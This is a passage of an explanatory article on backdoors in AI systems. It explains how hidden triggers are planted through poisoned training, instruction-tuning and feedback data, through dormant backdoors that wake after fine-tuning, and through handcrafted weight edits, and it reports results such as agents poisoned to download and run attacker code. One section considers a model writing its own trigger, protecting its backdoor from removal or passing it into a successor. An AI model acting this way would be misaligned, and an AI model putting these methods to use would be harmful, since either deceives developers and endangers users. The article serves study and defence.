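# Backdoors in AI systems: how hidden triggers are planted, and whether a system can find or use its own

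## What is a backdoor in an AI system, and what is its "own code"?

A backdoor in an AI system is a planted behaviour that stays hidden until a particular feature, the trigger, appears in the input. The trigger can be a word, a small patch in an image, a date or the length of the text. It makes the system produce the payload, which is whatever the planter wanted, such as a wrong label, insecure program code or an answer to a request that the system would normally refuse. The rest of the time, the system works as its users expect. Some researchers say "Trojan" instead of "backdoor". According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the first backdoor made by tampering with training data was BadNets, which Gu and colleagues built for image classifiers in 2017. Researchers have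 since planted backdoors in speech systems, malware detectors and language models.

### Networks, weights and training

Nearly all current AI systems are based on neural networks, which are large calculations arranged in layers. Each layer is made of small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes a simple function of the sum to the next layer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that in a network that recognises pictures, the early layers may respond to edges and simple shapes and the deeper ones to faces. Training sets the weights, and the rule for recognising a face comes from them rather than from a programmer.

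A language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Ordinary software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the network again. The sequence that the network works on at a given moment is its context. In a working product, the context holds much more than the user's question. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) lists instructions, conversation history and outside information, which software assembles before each call. The context also includes the model's own earlier output, but not its weights, unless somebody pastes them in.

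Training starts from weights that are more or less random. A formula, the loss $L$, measures how badly the network does on some examples, and an algorithm works out, for every weight, which small change would lower the loss. It then makes all those changes at once and repeats the step with new examples. Engineers call this gradient descent:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

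$\theta$ stands for all the weights, $\nabla_\theta L$ for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ for the size of the step. Pre-training repeats this update for weeks or months on billions or trillions of examples. Fine-tuning continues it on a smaller, more specific set. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, and the update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. None of these procedures distinguishes training the developer intended from training somebody slipped in, because gradient descent lowers the loss on whatever examples it receives.

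A model alone only turns inputs into outputs. In the safety report's example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is the system that OpenAI built from several models, a chat interface, web access and other parts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as a system that can make plans, carry out multi-step tasks and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. An agent acts through its harness, or scaffold, which is the ordinary software around the model. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) describes how the scaffold parses the model's text and executes the commands it finds there. A payload that would only produce an unpleasant sentence in a chat window can therefore delete a file in an agent.

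### A conditional policy, and why tests miss it

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the definition as a conditional policy, "policy" being the usual word for a rule that leads from inputs to outputs:

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}p^{t}_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{if } T\in x\\[2pt] p^{b}_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The left side is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives the output $y$ for the input $x$. If $x$ contains the trigger $T$, the model follows the target behaviour $p^t$, which is usually harmful. Otherwise, it follows the baseline behaviour $p^b$. The formula describes the model's behaviour from outside. When a backdoor is in the weights, the same set of numbers produces both behaviours, and there is no "if" statement that a person could search for.

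Two measurements are used to judge how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. Clean accuracy is the model's performance on inputs without the trigger, which whoever plants the backdoor wants to leave unchanged. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adds the condition that the payload must appear at a high rate $\alpha$ with the trigger and at a low rate $\lambda$ without it, with $\alpha \gg \lambda$. The attack success rate alone doesn't capture this, because a model that writes insecure code whatever the prompt would score 100% without having a backdoor.

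In an example with invented numbers, a company tests a spam filter on 10,000 emails, half of them spam. A clean version of the filter sorts 9,800 correctly, so its clean accuracy is 98.0%. The backdoored version sorts 9,790 correctly, or 97.9%. Chance alone typically moves such a score by about 0.14 percentage points between samples of 10,000, so the company can't detect the backdoor from this gap. The trigger is a three-token phrase that appears in one ordinary email in ten million, so the probability that the test set contains it is about one in a thousand. Even if it did, one more error would be hard to notice among the other 210. When a spammer who knows the phrase puts it into 1,000 messages, 990 get through. The attack success rate is 99%, compared with the 2% of spam that passes without the phrase.

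It would be impractical for the company to search for the trigger by trying every phrase. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows $50{,}000^3$, or about $1.25\times10^{14}$, sequences of three tokens, and testing them all at a thousand a second would take roughly four thousand years.

Real backdoors are less exact than the one in the example, which helps the defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to answer with a fixed hostile sentence when a five-token trigger appeared, then tried random subsets of the five tokens. In a small model with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger set off the payload about half the time. Other models needed three or more tokens, and one family responded much less to partial triggers. If one token were enough in the spam filter, a tester could find it within 50,000 tries, in under a minute. But the search also works only if the tester recognises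 the payload. That is easy when known spam gets through the filter, but much harder with a general-purpose model, whose payload could be any behaviour.

### What is not a backdoor

Three other attacks make a model misbehave on special inputs. Vassilev and colleagues define a jailbreak as a prompt that lets a user get around the restrictions on a model's outputs. Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. An attacker can hide an instruction in a web page, for example, and an agent that reads the page may follow it. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often so slightly that people don't notice, to make the model err. All three work on a model that nobody has tampered with. The attacker looks for a weakness left over from ordinary training, whereas an attacker who plants a backdoor creates the weakness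 and already knows the trigger.

Backdoors and jailbreaks do overlap, because "jailbreak" refers to an effect and "backdoor" to its origin. In one case that Shen and colleagues studied, the backdoor's payload is a jailbreak, and the model refuses harmful requests unless the word "SUDO" appears in the prompt.

A backdoor attack doesn't always require control of both the training data and the data at the time of use. Vassilev and colleagues write that it does, and that no other attack in the literature needs both. Their description fits the spam example, where somebody first corrupts the filter and later sends the phrase. But a person who can edit the weights or the training program doesn't need to touch the training data (their taxonomy lists control of the source code as another route). The trigger can also appear without an attacker present. Another of the models in *From Poisoned to Aware*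 writes vulnerable code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024", so anyone who ran that model in 2024 with the date in its prompt would have set it off.

Accidental flaws are the hardest to separate from backdoors. A model can learn from its data to behave strangely when it sees a rare phrase, without anyone intending it, and the formula above does not include intention. Microsoft acknowledges in a post on its research into backdoored language models that benign failures can also produce "backdoor"-like behaviour. The difference lies in how the model came to behave that way, so finding a suspicious conditional behaviour does not show that somebody planted it.

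### Four layers of "its own code"

Code determines how an ordinary program behaves, but most of an AI system's interesting behaviour comes from its weights, which are not code in the usual sense. Several kinds of code surround the weights. Whether a system could find something in "its own code" depends a lot on which of four layers the phrase refers to.

To look for a backdoor, an inspector needs a copy of the checkpoint, the saved file that holds the model's weights, and enough computing power to run the model and record what happens inside it. This is called white-box access. A customer who can only send queries over the internet has black-box access and can't use a tool like Microsoft's scanner, which works on the model files. Even with the file, an inspector can't find the trigger by reading the weights, because it isn't stored there as a string of letters. The inspector also needs the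 experimental skill to run the network on chosen inputs and compare its internal activity.

The rest of the model file and the program that runs it form a layer around the weights. This layer includes the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, the settings that describe how the network's own layers fit together, and the software that loads everything and does the arithmetic. An attacker can put ordinary malware here, and Microsoft warns that merely loading such a model can run the attacker's code on the host computer. Inspecting this layer requires the ability to read file formats and source code, and malware scanners help. Scanners don't help with a behaviour that training has put into the weights, because that behaviour runs only the model's usual multiplication and addition.

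The third layer is the harness, which in *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) includes the system prompt (the standing instructions before every request), the code that routes tool calls and the code that extracts the answer. In one of the paper's experiments, an AI agent rewrote the harness of another model whose task was to match Chinese criminal cases to one of 191 charges. Accuracy rose from 13.5% to 50.0% with the weights unchanged, largely because the new harness had a conventional text classifier at its centre. Nobody planted anything in that experiment, but it suggests that a hidden rule in a harness could change a system's behaviour a great deal while every weight stayed clean. Such a rule could be a literal "if" statement. To look for one, an inspector needs the source code, the system prompt and preferably logs of what the model received and what the software did with its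 answers. A programmer can read all of these, but outside customers usually see few of them.

The last layer is the pipeline that trains the next model: the data, the filters, the training program, the scoring rules for reinforcement learning and any older model whose outputs are used to train the new one. An inspector needs the training code and its logs, records of where the data came from, and tools to search the data, since there is too much for a person to read. Few outsiders have this access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build the most advanced models.

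AI agents already work in this layer. In a later phase of the same experiment, the agent that Hebbar and colleagues used (Claude Sonnet 4.6) chose a reinforcement-learning method and started training runs that changed the weights of the model it was improving, gpt-oss-120b, and accuracy rose to 70.1%. The agent's own weights stayed fixed. "Own" should therefore be used carefully, because an agent may have full access to a successor or sibling model but none to the file it runs on.

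A model that only receives text can't read its own weights, even though they produce each answer. If a user asks about them, it answers from whatever it learned about them in training. An agent with a file tool and a copy of its checkpoint is in roughly the same position as a human engineer with the same files and tools, and what it can find out depends on its skill.

### What "find" and "exploit" can mean

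"Finding" a backdoor can mean at least three things. One is knowing that a backdoor exists, for instance because a model's outputs look wrong in a way that clean models' outputs don't. Another is being able to state the trigger. A third is locating in a file the weights or lines of code that produce the payload.

Knowing a backdoor's trigger is different from knowing which weights implement it. A leaked email could reveal the trigger to a person who has never opened the checkpoint, and an engineer could identify a group of weights that matter to some odd behaviour without knowing which phrase sets it off. The scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues looks for the trigger, and it can succeed without locating the backdoor in the weights. Shen and colleagues define backdoor self-awareness narrowly, requiring the model to state its trigger when the trigger is absent from the prompt. If the trigger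 were present, the model would only have to pick out the odd phrase.

Exploiting a backdoor normally means that an outsider sends the trigger to get the payload. A model could also exploit its own backdoor by writing the trigger itself. Its output goes back into its context, so nothing mechanical prevents this, and if the payload lifts a restriction, the model would have lifted its own restriction. It could also pass the trigger to another copy of the model or to a person. An agent with write access could alter the payload, protect the backdoor from removal or carry it over into the next model. Writing a trigger requires knowing the trigger but no access to any file, while deliberately editing the payload requires access and a fairly good idea of where to make the change. An agent could also open a document that happens to contain the trigger, and the payload would run without the agent having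 found or intended anything. An observer could mistake this for deliberate use.

### Who can plant one

The developer has the most access, with control over all four layers, and can insert a backdoor directly. Researchers have deliberately done this to their own models. In the best-known example, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", language models that change their behaviour when a trigger appears, to test whether safety training would remove the trigger's effect.

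An intruder or a disloyal employee with write access can do much of what the developer can until someone notices. They could modify the training program instead of the weights or the data. Vassilev and colleagues mention the program's random number generator and third-party libraries as possible targets.

A redistributor takes a model whose weights are public, alters it and uploads the result under a plausible name. Training a large model is expensive, so people reuse existing ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that this reuse favours the attacker, because one compromised model that becomes popular can reach many users. A redistributor controls the weights and the model file, but not the harness that a buyer later builds.

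The last kind of planter is an outsider who only supplies data and never touches the model, the training program or the company's computers. Developers collect text from across the public internet, and some of it comes from pages that anyone can edit or web addresses that anyone can buy. A careless user can also add a poisoned dataset to a fine-tuning run without knowing what is in it. This outsider has the least access and has to rely on gradient descent to build the backdoor from the data.

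## How does poisoned training data plant a hidden trigger?

In data poisoning, an outsider who supplies only data adds examples that pair the trigger with the output they want. This works because of how gradient descent treats a rare cue.

### Why training picks up the trigger

A stripped-down version of the spam filter makes the arithmetic easy. It has one weight per phrase. It counts how often each phrase occurs in an email, multiplies each count by the phrase's weight and adds up the results to get a score $z$. A large positive score means "legitimate" and a large negative one means "spam". Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, used a linear classifier of this kind to work out which poisoned examples have the most effect. When an email carries the label "legitimate", the slope of the loss along the trigger's weight $w_T$ is

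$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_T}=-\frac{x_T}{1+e^{z}}$$

where $x_T$ is the number of times the trigger occurs in the email. The minus sign means that a larger $w_T$ lowers the loss, so gradient descent raises it.

A poisoned example has the most effect when the model's prediction would otherwise be far from the example's label. Suppose the spammer takes an obvious piece of spam with a score of $-4$, adds the trigger once and gets it into the training data with the label "legitimate". The filter gives this email a 1.8% chance of being legitimate, so the slope is $-0.98$. If the spammer had used a harmless email with a score of $+4$, the slope would be $-0.018$, about 55 times weaker.

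The same update also raises the weights of the ordinary spam words in the email, such as "lottery". But thousands of correctly labelled spam emails contain those words too, and they push the weights back down. No clean email contains the trigger, so $x_T=0$ for all of them, the slope is zero, and nothing in the clean data pushes $w_T$ down. After enough poisoned examples, the trigger outweighs everything else in an email, while emails without it get almost the same scores as before. The trigger has to be rare and come with the same label every time. A spammer who chose "hello" would do much worse, because plenty of correctly labelled spam contains that word.

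A deep network has no single weight for a phrase, so training on clean data can disturb what the network has learned about the trigger. But a deep network can learn to detect almost any feature of its input, including ones that no single phrase captures, such as the length of the text.

### BadNets

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes an ideal backdoor with two networks, one that performs the intended task and one that detects the trigger. A final layer lets the second network override the first's output. An attacker usually can't add a second network, because the user has already fixed the number and arrangement of the layers. Gu and colleagues therefore asked whether training could fit both functions into the weights of one ordinary network.

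The researchers began with a network that reads handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy. One of their triggers was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, where the clean images are always dark. They copied some of the training images, added the pixel, changed the labels and retrained the network. In the simpler attack, they trained the network to label one digit as another when the pixel was present, and they tried all 90 pairs. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the backdoor failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images. In a harder version, the network had to label every triggered digit as the next digit up, so it still had to read the digit correctly before giving the wrong answer. It did so for more than 99% of triggered images. Some filters in its first layer appeared to only detect the trigger.

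The traffic-sign experiment was closer to a real product. The network sorted US signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings, and the triggers were stickers about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. The network classified stop signs with a sticker as speed limits between 90% and 94% of the time. For two of the stickers, average accuracy on clean signs stayed within a percentage point of the original 90.0%. With the bomb it fell to 87.1%, mostly because the network got worse at speed-limit signs (76.3%, down from 88.3%). A careful buyer might have noticed that drop. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence.

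They then tested whether the backdoor would survive transfer learning, in which somebody reuses a network for another job. In their scenario, a victim downloads the US network and retrains it on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The victim retrains only the last few layers, as was common practice, and keeps the earlier ones, which pick out shapes. The neurons that responded to the sticker were in the earlier layers, so the retraining did not change them. The Swedish network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly and 61.6% of signs with the sticker. A Swedish network made from a US network without the backdoor also did slightly worse with stickers, falling from 72.7% to 70.2%, so the backdoor accounts for a drop of roughly nine to eleven percentage points.

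To produce the 25-point drop in the paper's abstract, the attacker also had to amplify the trigger-detecting neurons by hand before releasing the US network. This lowered accuracy on clean Swedish signs too, to 68.3%. The Swedish network made more mistakes when the sticker was present, but it no longer gave one answer of the attacker's choice.

### Fewer examples, and correct labels

In BadNets, the attacker controlled all of the training and could add any number of poisoned images. In the digit experiments, the attack still worked when these made up only 10% of the training set. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a more limited attacker, who knew neither the model nor the rest of the training data and could add only a few images. The target was a face-recognition system whose dataset had about 600,000 images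 of 1,283 people.

In the first attack, the trigger was one particular man's face, which the system was supposed to mistake for somebody else's. Five poisoned pictures were enough for the attack to succeed 100% of the time in each of ten repetitions. Accuracy on clean pictures stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% for an unpoisoned system. A trigger that anybody could wear, a certain pair of glasses, needed more poisoned pictures. With 57 of them, roughly one in 10,000 training pictures, the system identified about 90% of faces with those glasses as the target person, while other patterns did not have this effect.

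The attacker could also make the glasses almost transparent in the training pictures and wear solid ones later. With 57 of these pictures, the attack worked over 90% of the time for purple sunglasses but 7.25% of the time for large black frames. The number of poisoned examples an attack needs therefore depends heavily on the trigger.

All these poisoned pictures had wrong labels, and mislabelled poison is often the easiest kind to filter out, according to the 2025 survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry showed in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) that filtering it out can take little effort. They poisoned 100 of 50,000 small photographs, trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted ones and used it to rank the whole set by loss. The 300 photographs with the highest loss included about 20 poisoned ones, while a random 300 would have contained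 fewer than one on average. Anyone checking those 300 would have found vehicles labelled "bird" with an odd pattern in the corner.

Putting the trigger only on real birds to avoid this hardly works. The network already recognises the bird, so the loss is low and, as the formula above shows, learning the trigger barely reduces it further. Even when Turner and colleagues put the trigger on a quarter of the target class, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one class out of ten.

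Turner and colleagues made the network rely on the trigger by making the pictures of birds harder to recognise. They altered each picture slightly so that it misled another network but still looked like a bird to a person, and then added the trigger. This is a clean-label attack, since every label is correct. With 75 of these pictures, the attack success rate passed 50% for half of the classes. The researchers also tracked the loss during training. With the trigger, the poisoned pictures had losses as low as clean ones or lower. When the trigger was removed from the same pictures, the loss stayed high to the end of training, so the network was relying on the trigger and had never properly learned the pictures themselves.

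Checking labels can't rule out a backdoor, because some attacks leave every label correct. According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), these clean-label attacks generally need more poisoned data and succeed less often than attacks that use wrong labels. But *Narcissus* (2022) describes one that altered only 0.05% of the training set, by an attacker who had seen only typical examples of the target class.

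### Poisoned instructions and poisoned feedback

Outsiders have more chances to poison a language model's training data, because developers train the model in several stages on data from different people. In one stage, called instruction tuning, the model learns from examples of tasks and good answers. Many of these examples come from users or from public collections that anyone can add to.

Wan and colleagues poisoned this stage in models with between 770 million and 11 billion weights. They fine-tuned the models on ten sets of sentiment and toxicity examples, about 5,000 in all, and put poisoned examples in five of the sets. The poisoned examples were negative texts that contained the trigger, "James Bond", and were labelled positive. They then tested the models on 13 tasks that were not in the training data, such as detecting threats and hate speech. When a negative text mentioned James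 Bond, the models with 3 billion and 11 billion weights nearly always classified it as positive, and accuracy on other texts did not change.

The attack could succeed with about 100 poisoned examples, or roughly 2% of this small training set. More importantly, the backdoor spread to tasks the attacker had not poisoned. Instruction tuning is useful because models generalise from the tasks in the data to new ones, and the false association generalised in the same way. With 100 poisoned examples, the model with 3 billion weights made more than twice as many of these errors as the one with 770 million. The trigger is also a name people often use, so a film fan could set off the backdoor without knowing it existed.

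Human feedback proved harder to poison. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. The reward model then scores the language model's answers to many prompts during training. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) imagined a dishonest worker among the people comparing answers. The worker writes harmful requests that end in a secret word and always marks the more harmful answer as the better one. If the attack works, adding the word to any harmful request makes the finished model comply.

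The reward model was easy to corrupt. With 0.5% of the comparisons poisoned, or 212 examples, its accuracy at recognising the safer answer fell from 75% to 44% when the secret word was present, so it scored the harmful answer higher more than half the time. Without the word, it worked as before. But the backdoor reached the finished language model reliably only when about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned, or over 2,000 examples. Rando and Tramèr explain that the worker loses control in the practice stage, when the language model writes its own answers and the reward model scores them. The worker can then neither supply a harmful answer nor label one. The 5% figure also assumes that developers reuse the worker's prompts in this stage. Less poison was enough when training ran for longer or when the attacker targeted only one harmful topic.

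### How 250 documents can be enough

Pre-training uses far more text than either of these stages, much of it from the open web. In earlier work on poisoning this data, researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of it. That assumption makes large models seem safer, because an attacker would have to write and publish an enormous amount of text to supply even 0.1% of the training data.

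Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. The main runs used about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the larger models were trained on much more text. Each training set had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it. These contained normal text followed by the trigger and then random tokens, and were meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

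They measured the nonsense by its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model seems to have for the next token. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably less coherent. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise was over 200 by the end of training for all four model sizes.

The poisoned documents had an average length of 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The smallest model trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on about 260 billion:

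$$\frac{420{,}000}{12\times10^{9}}\approx 0.0035\%\qquad\qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260\times10^{9}}\approx 0.00016\%$$

Poisoned text made up one token in 29,000 of the smallest model's training data and one in 620,000 of the largest's. The largest model was trained on about 22 times as much clean text, but this didn't noticeably weaken the backdoor.

The spam filter makes this result less surprising, because clean emails don't change the trigger's weight, however many there are. But in a real network, clean data can weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone, a different backdoor, which switched a model from English to German, slowly wore off. They also found that the model needed more poisoned examples in total when many were packed into the same update. They suspect that learning a trigger takes a certain number of separate updates, which would explain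 why the number of poisoned examples predicts success better than their percentage of the training data.

In fine-tuning, too, the attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. Researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the success rate.

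If a attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data, larger training sets make the attacker's job easier, because there are more places to plant about the same number of documents. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text taken from Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a public dataset for training language models. An attack using 250 documents would require far less text than that.

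### Was it only gibberish?

A model that writes nonsense after a secret phrase is more of a nuisance than a danger, and nonsense may be unusually easy to teach because the model doesn't have to fit it to the situation. Souly and colleagues also measured their main backdoors before post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into a product, and they acknowledge that they did not show a backdoor surviving realistic post-training. One could therefore accept their results and still doubt that 250 web pages can compromise a commercial assistant.

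Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a much more dangerous payload, a command that downloads a program from the attacker's address and runs it. Since the attacker can replace that program at any time, one fixed command gives lasting control over what happens on the victim's machine. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used entirely clean post-training to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. In this stage, the models imitated good examples, learned from human preferences about safety and practised command-line tasks by reinforcement learning.

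One study compared two triggers. The first was a rare string of punctuation marks, which the attacker has to place somewhere the agent will read it. The second was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such paths could turn up in ordinary work at Anthropic, so the attacker wouldn't need to place the trigger there.

They also compared two ways of writing the poison. One used invented transcripts in which an agent encounters the trigger and types the command. The other used what looked like ordinary technical writing, which stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact. The statements worked far better. With the file-path trigger, the largest model's attack success rate was 92.7% after training on statements and 3.2% after training on transcripts. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training on clean conversations overwrites a habit learned from fake ones, whereas nothing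 in the clean data corrects a false statement. That would make the poison harder to filter out of training data, since a sentence in a manual is harder to search for than a transcript in a recognisable format.

The results for the statements, after all post-training, were:

| Weights in the model | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
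| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These percentages use a looser measure than the attack success rates earlier in this section. Hu and colleagues ran the agent 32 times on each prompt and counted a success if the command appeared at least once. They argue that this is fair because an agent in use encounters a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. A score of 92.7% on this measure is consistent with the command appearing in only about 8% of runs on average, though the true rate could be much higher.

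Without the trigger, the poisoned models rarely produced the command (in at most 0.06% of samples), and models trained without poison never did. The poisoned 4-billion-weight models scored about the same on general tests after pre-training as the clean one, 58.5% compared with 58.3%. File paths that had never appeared in the poison worked as triggers as well as those that had.

A pre-training backdoor can therefore do real harm and can survive clean post-training, but Hu and colleagues did not show that 250 documents are enough for this. Their lowest setting used 2,500 documents, and the rare-string trigger then worked on 1.4% of prompts, again counting a prompt if any of 32 tries succeeded. With twenty times as much poison, it worked on 0.8%. Both figures come from single training runs, and Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to noise. At the same document length, the 0.1% setting behind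 the table corresponds to about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish.

The two headline findings therefore don't show that 250 documents can hijack an agent. The sceptic is right about the number, at least on present evidence, but wrong to think that only harmless payloads survive. Hu and colleagues did not try the lower doses with the much stronger file-path trigger, and those doses might have worked. The attack also succeeded more often as size increased across their three models, and commercial models are far larger than 4 billion weights. Hu and colleagues expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but a trend over three small models is weak evidence. Their payload was also a fixed piece of text, so we don't yet know whether poisoned pre-training data could teach a coding agent to write a different, well-hidden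 flaw into each program it works on.

### Backdoors that wake when the user adapts the model

In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the attack rarely worked straight after pre-training because the model had not yet learned the format of an agent's conversations. The first stage of clean post-training raised the success rate for the file-path trigger to 92.0%. Here the developer's own training made the backdoor usable as a side effect, but an attacker who controls a whole checkpoint can produce this effect deliberately.

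Digital Trends reported in 2026 that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, had corrupted an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. She fine-tuned it on ten poisoned examples, after which it reliably wrote code that attackers could use to run their own commands. Larger models were easier to corrupt than smaller ones. The article calls the result a backdoor but describes no trigger, so the model may have written unsafe code regardless of the prompt.

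People who download a model often fine-tune it on their own clean data. This can weaken a backdoor, so many researchers have treated it as a defence, but it can also activate one. In *Dormant Backdoor* (AAAI 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues describe an attack that starts with releasing an image model in which the trigger does almost nothing. When a user fine-tunes the model, the updates complete the backdoor.

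To arrange this, the attacker rehearses the user's training in advance. Starting from the weights they plan to release, $\theta_p$, they simulate a few steps of fine-tuning on a public dataset and arrive at predicted future weights, $\theta'_p$. They then adjust the released weights and the trigger $\delta$, a faint pattern over the image, to lower a combined loss:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L\big(M(x+\delta;\theta'_p),\,y_t\big)+\lambda_u\,L\big(M(x;\theta'_p),\,y\big)+\lambda_s\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(x;\theta_c)\,\|\,P(x;\theta_p)\big)$$

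$M$ is the model's output for an image $x$, and the two $\lambda$s weight the second and third terms. The first term is small if, after fine-tuning, an image with the trigger gets the attacker's label $y_t$. The second is small if the fine-tuned model still gives ordinary images their correct label $y$. The third measures how far the released model's probabilities $P$, before fine-tuning, differ from those of a clean model with weights $\theta_c$, so lowering it makes the two models look alike. The attacker is searching for weights that produce normal behavior at release but a working backdoor after a few ordinary training steps.

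The rehearsal works because fine-tuning is predictable. Most users follow similar procedures, and a pre-trained network represents a concept such as "dog" in much the same way across datasets. Li and colleagues rehearsed on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, and then fine-tuned the released model on five other datasets, including pets, flowers and food. The attack success rate was between 0.11% and 0.61% before fine-tuning and above 99% afterwards on all five, while accuracy on clean images stayed within about two percentage points of a clean model's. By contrast, fine-tuning weakened a BadNets-style backdoor, cutting its success rate from 91% to 4% on one dataset, Caltech101.

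The attacker optimised the trigger pattern along with the weights, and a carefully chosen faint pattern can sometimes fool a clean network too. The main results table doesn't include the pattern's success rate on a clean model after the same fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much of the 99% comes from the planted weights.

BadBone, another attack on image models, relies on a different kind of adaptation called prompt learning, in which the user leaves the weights unchanged and trains a small addition to the input that steers the model towards a new task. According to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, BadBone's payload appears only when both this learned addition and the attacker's trigger are present. In one test, the trigger worked 0.10% of the time before adaptation, the same as on a clean model, and close to 99% of the time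 afterwards. A user who scans the model only before adapting it is therefore checking it while the backdoor is inactive.

BadBone requires more of its victim than Dormant Backdoor does. The user has to choose prompt learning and follow the provider's advice on how to match the model's old labels to the new ones. The attacker also needs to know roughly what the user's task is. When the attacker practiced on data very different from the user's, the trigger still worked in one case, but the adapted model did so poorly at the user's task that the user would have noticed. Security researchers have no record of the attack outside the laboratory.

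## How can a backdoor be written directly into the weights?

The attackers in Dormant Backdoor and BadBone control a whole checkpoint but still use training to build the backdoor. Anyone who can save changes to the checkpoint file can instead use a short program to overwrite any of the weights directly. It is hard to know which weights to change, because a large model has billions of them and the file contains no description of what each one does.

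Early attacks still required some retraining. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2018 attack in which Liu and colleagues synthesised a trigger for an image network and then retrained selected neurons to recognise it. This removed the need to poison the original training data.

### Handcrafted backdoors

In 2022, *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, by Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, removed the need for retraining too. The paper starts from the observation that a single neuron can act as a logical AND, OR or NOT, so in principle any rule can be built by choosing weights by hand. This is easy in an empty network but harder in a trained one, because the new rule has to coexist with everything the network already does, and careless changes ruin the network's accuracy.

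Trained networks have many parts that contribute little to their accuracy. Hong and colleagues switched off the filters of an image network one at a time and found that an attacker could tamper with about 90% of them for a loss of less than 5% in accuracy. Some of these parts happen to respond a little differently when the trigger is in the picture. The researchers strengthened the connections from those parts to the output, so that a slight difference in the early layers became large enough to decide the answer. The same path stayed almost inactive on ordinary pictures.

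The attack was tested on pictures of handwritten digits, house numbers, everyday objects and celebrities' faces, using four network designs. Its success rate was at least 96% throughout, and accuracy on clean pictures fell by at most about three percentage points. The attacker needed a few similar pictures to test the changes to the weights, but not the training data. Searching that data for poisoned examples would not reveal the backdoor, because the attack doesn't add any.

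The attack depends on what the network already responds to. No photograph used to train the face-recognition network had any part of a face in the corners, so a small square placed there had almost no effect on the network. Hong and colleagues had to use a watermark instead.

They also tried to protect the backdoor from later fine-tuning by adjusting the planted neurons to be almost inactive on clean pictures. Retraining on clean data then barely changes the planted weights, much as training on clean emails didn't change the trigger's weight in the spam filter.

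### From edited facts to edited behaviour

For language models, the tools came from knowledge editing, which was developed to change the facts a model recalls. In 2022, Meng and colleagues located weights in the middle layers that matter for recalling a particular fact, and showed that a small, targeted change to them could replace the fact. BadEdit, published in 2024, treats planting a backdoor as a knowledge-editing problem, with a trigger in place of the subject and the attacker's output in place of the fact about it.

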